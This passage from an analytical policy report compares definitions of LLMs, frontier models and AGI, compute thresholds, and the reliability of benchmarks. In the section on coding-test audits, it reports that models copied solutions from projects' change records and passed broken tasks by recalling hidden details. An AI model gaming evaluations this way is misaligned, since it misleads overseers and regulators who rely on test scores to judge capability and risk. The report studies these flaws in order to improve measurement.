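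| Whisper | Doubtful: three related language tasks | Arguably: adaptable within speech | No: about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, narrow | No: under 10²⁶ FLOP | No: narrow range | No: speech only | No: one field |
| Image generator | No: makes pictures | Yes: adaptable to many kinds of picture | Probably: 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, images from text | No: under 10²⁶ FLOP | No: pictures only | No: pictures only | No: one field |
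| ESM3 | No: proteins, not natural language | Yes: many tasks in one domain | Probably not: no language, images or video | No: 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No: one domain | No: proteins only | No: one field |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes: many language tasks | Yes: wide range of tasks | Yes: clearly general | ? Very probably: compute not public | Arguably, once in a product | No: fails at ordinary physical tasks | ? Depends on which people it must match; danger not known |
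| Claude Code with Fable 5.2 | No: a system that contains an LLM | No: a system, not a model | No: a system built on one | No: a system built on one | Arguably: broad range of computer work | No: fails at ordinary physical tasks | ? As for Fable 5.2, with more ability to act |

### Small and specialised models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models probably don't cover ESM3, which generates protein sequences and structures. EvolutionaryScale reported that the largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about one and a half times the training compute of the Llama model, which the rules do cover. ESM3 learns much as BERT does, by recovering hidden tokens, but the LLM entry in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), the draft amendment on generative AI, requires natural language. The foundation model entry is easier to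 meet because a model can qualify with uses in a single domain, and biologists can use ESM3 to predict a protein's structure, complete a partial sequence or design a new protein.

The rule of thumb for compute, 6 × P × D, counts a token every time the model processes it. ESM3 went through its training data more than twice, so using only the 771 billion distinct tokens for D gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the published figure.

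None of the categories in the table would impose safety duties on ESM3, although its developer, EvolutionaryScale, saw a risk. The company removed viral proteins and proteins on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins from the training data of the downloadable version. ESM3 also exceeded the threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 executive order by a factor of ten, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

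The image generator's exact figure is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, only 8% above the 10²³ threshold. The Commission allows a 30% margin for estimates, so the developer could honestly report 8 × 10²² FLOP and fall below the threshold.

Whisper's training compute is far below any threshold. OpenAI trained the original large version for about a million steps on batches of 256 clips, each thirty seconds long, or 268 million clips in total (many of them repeats). Its published design implies roughly 8 × 10¹² operations per clip, so training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. It is harder to decide whether Whisper is an LLM, because the ISO/IEC entry sets no minimum size or number of tasks. Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters and can transcribe, translate and identify languages.

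### Why a frontier model is arguably AGI in the weak sense

ISO/IEC 22989 requires an AGI system to handle a broad range of tasks at a satisfactory level. There is a good case that Fable 5.2 meets this requirement once it is in a product, even a plain chat window. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes giving it work in several unrelated fields. When he asked it to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, it read the code of two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first attempt. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and drafted a newsletter for equipment sales staff. Mollick writes that he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan.

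The case against depends on what "satisfactory" means. Fable 5.2 also turned a famously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into a website. Mollick found no major errors, but he called the first version "accurate and joyless" and had to ask for changes more than once. A customer could reasonably call that unsatisfactory or regard it as ordinary feedback.

A standard that used the ISO/IEC definition of AGI today would therefore probably apply to products already on sale.

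The leading American companies rarely publish training compute, so outsiders cannot confirm that Fable 5.2 exceeds California's 10²⁶ threshold. It very probably does, since that much computing costs roughly $110 million at the chip rent assumed earlier, a modest sum for such a company. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the model meets the Ban Act's danger criterion, because nobody has published a test of whether a model could disempower humanity.

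Whether Fable 5.2 meets the Act's performance test depends mainly on whom it is compared with. It matches an average adult across a broad range of tasks, since few adults can write a computer game or prove a theorem, but the evidence that it matches specialists is mixed. The choice would matter a great deal because, according to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

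### The agent product and the gap between model and system

Claude Code with Fable 5.2 can do more than the model alone, but it does not meet the definitions of an LLM, a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model or a frontier model, all of which the model meets or probably meets. Those definitions cover only models, and Claude Code is a system. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it would be an AI agent, defined as an automated entity that responds to its environment and acts to achieve goals. It is also a "generative AI system" under the draft amendment, and the EU AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose AI systems.

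The product is still regulated in part, because Anthropic has duties for the model inside it. The gap matters more when another company builds the product. Suppose a start-up connects Fable 5.2 to its customers' email and bank accounts. Because the start-up has trained no model, it is neither a frontier developer under California law nor the provider of a general-purpose AI model under EU law. Yet it decides which accounts the agent can reach and whether a person must approve each payment.

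The tools and working conditions around a model can also affect its test results. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the Center for AI Safety set up models to do freelance work. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and gave them a tool for clicking and typing, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. This setup doesn't change the model's parameter count or training compute, so a scope clause based on those figures would apply to the model in the same way with or without it.

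Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so they count as one model under SB 53. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations working in those fields. A test of dangerous capability could therefore classify the two products differently, depending on whether abilities that safeguards block still count.

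### The claim that AGI has arrived

The weak sense of AGI causes little public argument because few people outside standards committees use it. The dispute of late 2026 is about stronger senses. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society pointed out that neither specified a definition or a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

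Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already had the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many faults. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current models have general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either.

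Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disagrees. He told Information Age he was confident that Astra could not do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also rejects the claim, because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against.

### Evidence from paid work

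The Remote Labor Index is probably the most direct test of definitions based on economic value. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 358 freelancers supplied the projects, which are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds if they judge its work at least as good.

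| Date of result | Best agent | Success rate | Projects out of 240, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first two results come from the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, and the third comes from Anthropic. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, so in November the leading model succeeded about twice as often as the one that prompted the September claims. Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better tools around the models.

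On this evidence, Fable 5.2 does not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The 41.3% rate is below half even with ties included, and the index leaves out work that people must do in person.

The result is much closer to the Competent level on the DeepMind grid, which requires the ability of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An agent as good as a typical freelancer at everything would win or tie at least about half of the comparisons. But a rate of 41.3% could also come from an agent that is excellent at some kinds of project and useless at others, and the mid-2026 results suggest something like this. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.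 Their success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer.

Human judging matters here because an automatic judge can be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

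Other results give less support to the claim that AGI has arrived. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general capability index. A model can therefore match a paid professional on two in five freelance projects and still fall short of an employer's standard. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since a freelance brief usually contains most of what the worker needs to know.

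### Evidence from mathematics

In mathematics, AI is well beyond the median professional. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The first formal version of the proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also helped to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

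VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several more results from the same ten days in November, including proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. A 16-year-old student obtained some of the smaller results with an AI program run from her laptop. The article says human researchers still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and work out what the results mean.

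These results would satisfy almost any requirement for performance in mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence of breadth. They also came from more than one system. An internal OpenAI model more capable than GPT-6 Astra solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and verified the proof. AGI Society warns against crediting one model with what several have done. The same caution applies to any of the definitions, since a company does not count as AGI just because its models would if they were combined.

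### Evidence from a simulated robot

ISO/IEC's strong sense of AGI includes physical tasks, and Artificial Analysis tested language models on such tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, for a total of 100 scored attempts per model.

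GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

A simulation differs from a real kitchen, and the robot's hands may have caused some of the failures. Still, a person can load a washing machine, so a system that cannot do so does not perform "all tasks that a human can perform". Physical skills are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now rank first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of models built for robots. In August 2026, the best system could reliably do 25% of the tasks on five benchmarks,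 succeeding in at least 80% of attempts. Three months later the figure was 43%, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

If two people use the same definition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, they disagree about facts. ISO/IEC's strong sense leaves little to dispute, because being unable to do laundry is enough to rule a system out. Walsh's disagreement with Chen and Belkin is mostly about the definition. He asks whether Astra matches "all human cognitive capabilities", which they do not think general intelligence requires, so he could accept all their arguments about what current models can do and still deny that Astra is generally intelligent.

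Johnson's objection is entirely about definitions, so more test scores would not answer it. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. Walsh says ARC-AGI-3, the set of game-like puzzles on which Astra did so well, tests only one part of intelligence, and he doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the model a genuine advance and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar environments. He asks how robust that ability is, and expects many problems in open-ended work where a computer can't check the answer. The mathematical results fit his view, since Lean checks proofs automatically. The rise in the Remote Labor Index counts somewhat against it, because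 the index includes tasks such as advertisements and floor plans, which no program can reliably check. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have also proposed ten varied tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

Reliability is a measurable part of this dispute. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. Two people can accept both figures and disagree about which one a "general" system should be judged by. The commentary also argues that the continuing dispute is itself evidence that AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would end the argument. This is unconvincing because people who mean different things by AGI could go on disagreeing even if they knew everything about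 the system.

Mollick avoids much of the confusion by first defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. He excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. Someone who disagrees can look for evidence using the same definition. Hong's result suggests that "almost" is generous, but the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index supports it as about right.

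The official results for the ten-ability AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues stop at GPT-5, so they do not cover any of the models in this dispute. Whether those models qualify could depend on long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

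## Whether a definition can be tested and how long it lasts

Two assessors who apply the same definition to the same system should reach the same verdict. If they don't, a company can look for an assessor who will give the verdict it wants. A definition also has to stay useful until its committee can revise it, and revising an international standard usually takes years.

A committee could measure agreement before it votes. It would ask two assessors to classify the same 100 models and count how often they agree, but the raw percentage misleads when few models qualify. Suppose each assessor puts 10 models in the frontier category, and only 4 are on both lists. They also agree on 84 models outside the category, so they agree on 88% overall. Two people who each picked 10 models at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

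κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

### Documents and compute estimates

Definitions based on how a model is built should do well in such a trial if they give figures, because two assessors with the developer's records will find the same parameter count. The draft ISO/IEC amendment's LLM entry gives no figure, so two assessors could agree that a model has 1.5 billion parameters but disagree about whether it is an LLM.

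Developers can also establish training compute fairly easily from their own records, but outsiders' estimates are much less reliable. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It believes another 22 models fall below the threshold but can't rule out that they reach it.

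When a developer publishes too little information to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. It plots scores against training compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the new model's scores. To test this method, Epoch AI held back models with known compute and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In two of the seven published comparisons, the estimate was above the EU's systemic-risk threshold when the actual compute was below it. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ was estimated at 2.0 × 10²⁵.

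Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models because they work through a problem at length before they answer, and this extra computation at run time raises their scores. Most leading models now reason this way, so outsiders have less information about them than about other models.

### What a benchmark score measures

Repeating a benchmark gives fairly stable results. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and compared its scores with those the developers had reported. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI got 84.8%. Mistral reported 48.6% for Mistral Large, and Epoch AI got 51.3%. Both differences are within the expected noise, but under a rule with a cutoff of 85%, Gemini would pass with Google's score and fail with Epoch AI's. The comparison covers one model per developer on a single test, and other benchmarks may be noisier.

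A test can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its designers intend, and psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to LLM benchmarks and distinguishes several kinds. For a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, four of them would mean:

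- **Face validity:** the tasks look like cyberattacks to someone who knows the field.
- **Content validity:** the tasks cover every important part of an attack, including finding unknown flaws as well as exploiting known ones.
- **Convergent validity:** models that do well also do well on other tests of cyberattacks.
- **Discriminant validity:** the scores do not simply follow those on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge.

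*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a latent factor model to check for the last two. In its simplest form, the score of model i on benchmark j is

xᵢⱼ = λⱼaᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the model's underlying ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, including chance and the quirks of the questions. If several mathematics tests all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together because they share the same a. A standard that names only one benchmark has no way to separate a from e.

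Combining benchmarks reduces the error but doesn't remove it. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (90% range 140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). A cutoff at 143.5 would separate the two models, although their ranges overlap. A rule that used the index would also have to specify a version, because Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026.

### Two audits of coding tests

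*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the flaws in AI benchmarks, which include commercial incentives and developers who game the results. The researcher Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

OpenAI's audits of two coding tests show how large the problem can be. Both tests give a model a real software project and a description of a change to make, then run hidden tests on the model's code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported on 138 of the 500 problems in the older test, chosen because a strong model often failed them. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. For example, one hidden test required a function with a particular name that the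 instructions never mentioned.

Such flaws make scores too low, but scores can also be too high if a model saw the test material during training, which is called contamination. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included both that setting and the software version that introduced it.

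OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of that test too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks, and OpenAI then had the flagged tasks checked in two ways:

| Reviewers | Broken tasks | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher's final judgement | 200 | 27.4% |
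| Five experienced software engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

The two reviews used the same categories of fault and differed by 49 tasks. The largest difference was over tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones, either because the tests were too lax or because it guessed or remembered details missing from the instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

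OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. A committee that had written the benchmark into a standard in March would have had to amend the standard before publishing it.

Benchmarks outside coding also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Scores still have some value, since flaws in under a third of the coding tasks cannot alone explain a rise of 57 points. Audits are also getting easier because AI models can now do much of the checking. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced an Epoch AI initiative to audit benchmarks in October.

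### Human baselines and lower bounds

For AGI and superintelligence, an assessor also needs a human score to compare with, and the result can depend on which people set it. On GPQA, a 2023 benchmark by David Rein and colleagues, experts in each question's subject scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. GPT-4 scored 39%, which is above the second group but far below the experts.

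An AI system's score also depends on how the tester runs the test. Its ability is the best score it could get under any setup:

ability = maxₛ score(s)

Here s stands for a combination of prompt, tools and time. A tester can try only a few combinations, so the measured score is a lower bound on ability. In an extreme case, an adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. The lower bound holds only if the test is sound, because memorised answers or lax grading can push a score above the model's ability on new problems.

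When a definition is based on dangerous capability, a positive test result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. A model that breaks into a well-protected system during a test has shown that it can do so, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or another week. Assessors are therefore likely to disagree mostly about models that failed. A standard can reduce this disagreement by setting a minimum testing effort, such as 100 attempts with named tools and a fixed budget.

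### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that fixed thresholds would probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. One of her examples is Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Training the Llama model took 7.2 × 10²³, about a fifth as much.

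Hooker also objected that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that the rules did not specify how to count operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since specified much of the counting method, at least in the EU.

### What has changed since 2024

When Hooker wrote, no deployed model exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first in its data to do so, and forecasts about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI counts 33 models above the lower threshold of 10²⁵, but the newest of these date from mid-2025, so the true number is surely higher by now. The median forecast for this threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models by the end of 2028, and GovAI gives a range of 103 to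 306.

Developers have found ways to improve models without more training. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below a training threshold could match those above it if its user uses enough compute at run time. But many methods plateau, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual run-time compute might waste most of it. Ord adds that regulators can't simply add run-time compute to the threshold, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which its developer cannot know before release.

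Small models benefit from large ones through distillation. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. An ability that only a few companies have today may therefore soon be available on many home computers, in models far below the threshold.

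The price of running models has also fallen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

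This makes Ord's problem worse, although it does not change any model's training compute. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, and its user can recognise a success. After a 13-fold price cut, the user can buy 13 attempts for the previous price of one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%.

The 13-fold figure is an average over five benchmarks, and other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall per year on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' subsidies may explain part of the fall. Even a 3.2-fold fall per year would reduce the price about 30-fold in three years.

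A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more large models that are no longer exceptional while missing small models with abilities that once needed enormous training runs. Heim and Koessler accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators will have to update the figures. They consider "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, a highly promising alternative. If methods became three times as efficient each year, an effective-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would correspond to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ actual FLOP after two years. That would catch more of the capable small models, but it would also give regulators more models to deal with. Somebody would also have to measure the efficiency gain, probably with benchmarks.

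### The timetable of Amendment 1

The draft amendment on generative AI shows how long a committee needs to define a few new terms.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | ISO registers the project |
| 21 October 2024 | Committee ballot opens |
| 25 August 2025 | National bodies begin voting on the enquiry draft |
| 26 October 2025 | Work on Amendment 2 begins |
| 17 November 2025 | Enquiry vote closes |
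| 17 March 2027 | Forecast date of European publication |

The whole process will take about 41 months if the forecast is right. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score kept falling 13-fold a year, it would fall about 30-fold in the 16 months between the end of the vote and publication. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, a month before the committee ballot, but the enquiry draft has no entry for reasoning models.

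The LLM entry should stay largely accurate during the wait because its wording is too vague to go out of date quickly. That vagueness also makes assessors disagree. A precise threshold would be easier to apply but would need revision sooner.

### Ways to keep a definition current

Legislators can let a regulator change compute thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. South Korea sets its threshold by presidential decree. These routes are much faster than passing a new law, but a company that plans a training run a year ahead can't be sure which threshold will apply. The power to change a threshold also may not be used, and the EU's figure of 10²⁵ was still unchanged in July 2026.

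A standards committee can put benchmarks and cutoffs in a dated annex, so that it can update them without changing the main text. This saves little time if changes to the annex need the same ballots as Amendment 1. ISO already has a quicker method for country codes, where a maintenance agency updates the list without a vote on the whole standard. An agency for AI benchmarks would have far more influence over who has to comply, so developers would lobby it hard. In Europe, the Commission would also have to approve each revision of a harmonised standard.

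Review clauses set a deadline for reconsidering a definition. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is slow for AI, while California requires a recommendation every year. A review may leave the definition unchanged. A stricter clause would make the definition expire unless the committee renewed it, but if the committee missed the deadline, the rule would no longer apply to anything.

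Expert panels, such as the EU's scientific panel, can deal with models that nobody foresaw. But developers cannot predict a panel's opinion the way they can calculate FLOP in advance. Experts can also disagree. OpenAI's two groups of reviewers did not fully agree on which coding tasks were broken, and judging whether a model is dangerous is harder.

Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%, much as the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. This would keep the workload manageable. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 is that only about 11 notable models will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. But harm depends on what a model can do, and its rank is a poor guide to that. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous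 after 50 better models have appeared. Developers also wouldn't know their rank until competitors had released their models.

The last option is to join several criteria with "or", so that a model qualifies through its compute, a benchmark or a panel's decision. The EU partly does this. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a company may therefore gain little by distilling a model to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP.

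Suppose each of three criteria misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly includes 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models included |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 30% | 5% |
| Any of the three ("or") | 0.3³ = 2.7% | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |
| All three ("and") | 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% | 0.05³ = 0.01% |

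Real errors are not independent. A capable distilled model might stay below the compute threshold and also do badly on the chosen benchmark, so an "or" rule would miss more than 2.7%. The rule still suits a filter that only triggers tests, but in a criminal ban it would put the developers of nearly three times as many harmless models at risk of prosecution.

### Results that would favour each kind of definition

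| Basis of the definition | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| How a model is built | Assessors with the records nearly always agree, and models with the same design share the same faults | New designs outside the definition have the same faults |
| Training compute | Year after year, dangerous abilities are much more common above the threshold than below it | Distilled models below the threshold do as well in danger tests |
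| Performance compared with people | Different tests rank models alike and predict success in real jobs | The verdict changes with the choice of people or software |
| Use | The same model causes harm in one use and none in others | Serious harm occurs before anyone has chosen a use |
| Dangerous capability | Independent teams find the same abilities, and few new ones appear after release | Users repeatedly achieve attacks that testers missed |

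Regulators could collect much of the evidence on training compute themselves. Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP already report to the European Commission, but the Commission gets much less information about models below that threshold, and it would need this information for comparison. It could have a random sample of the smaller models tested each year, with the same tools and effort, and lower the threshold if dangerous abilities were common among them.
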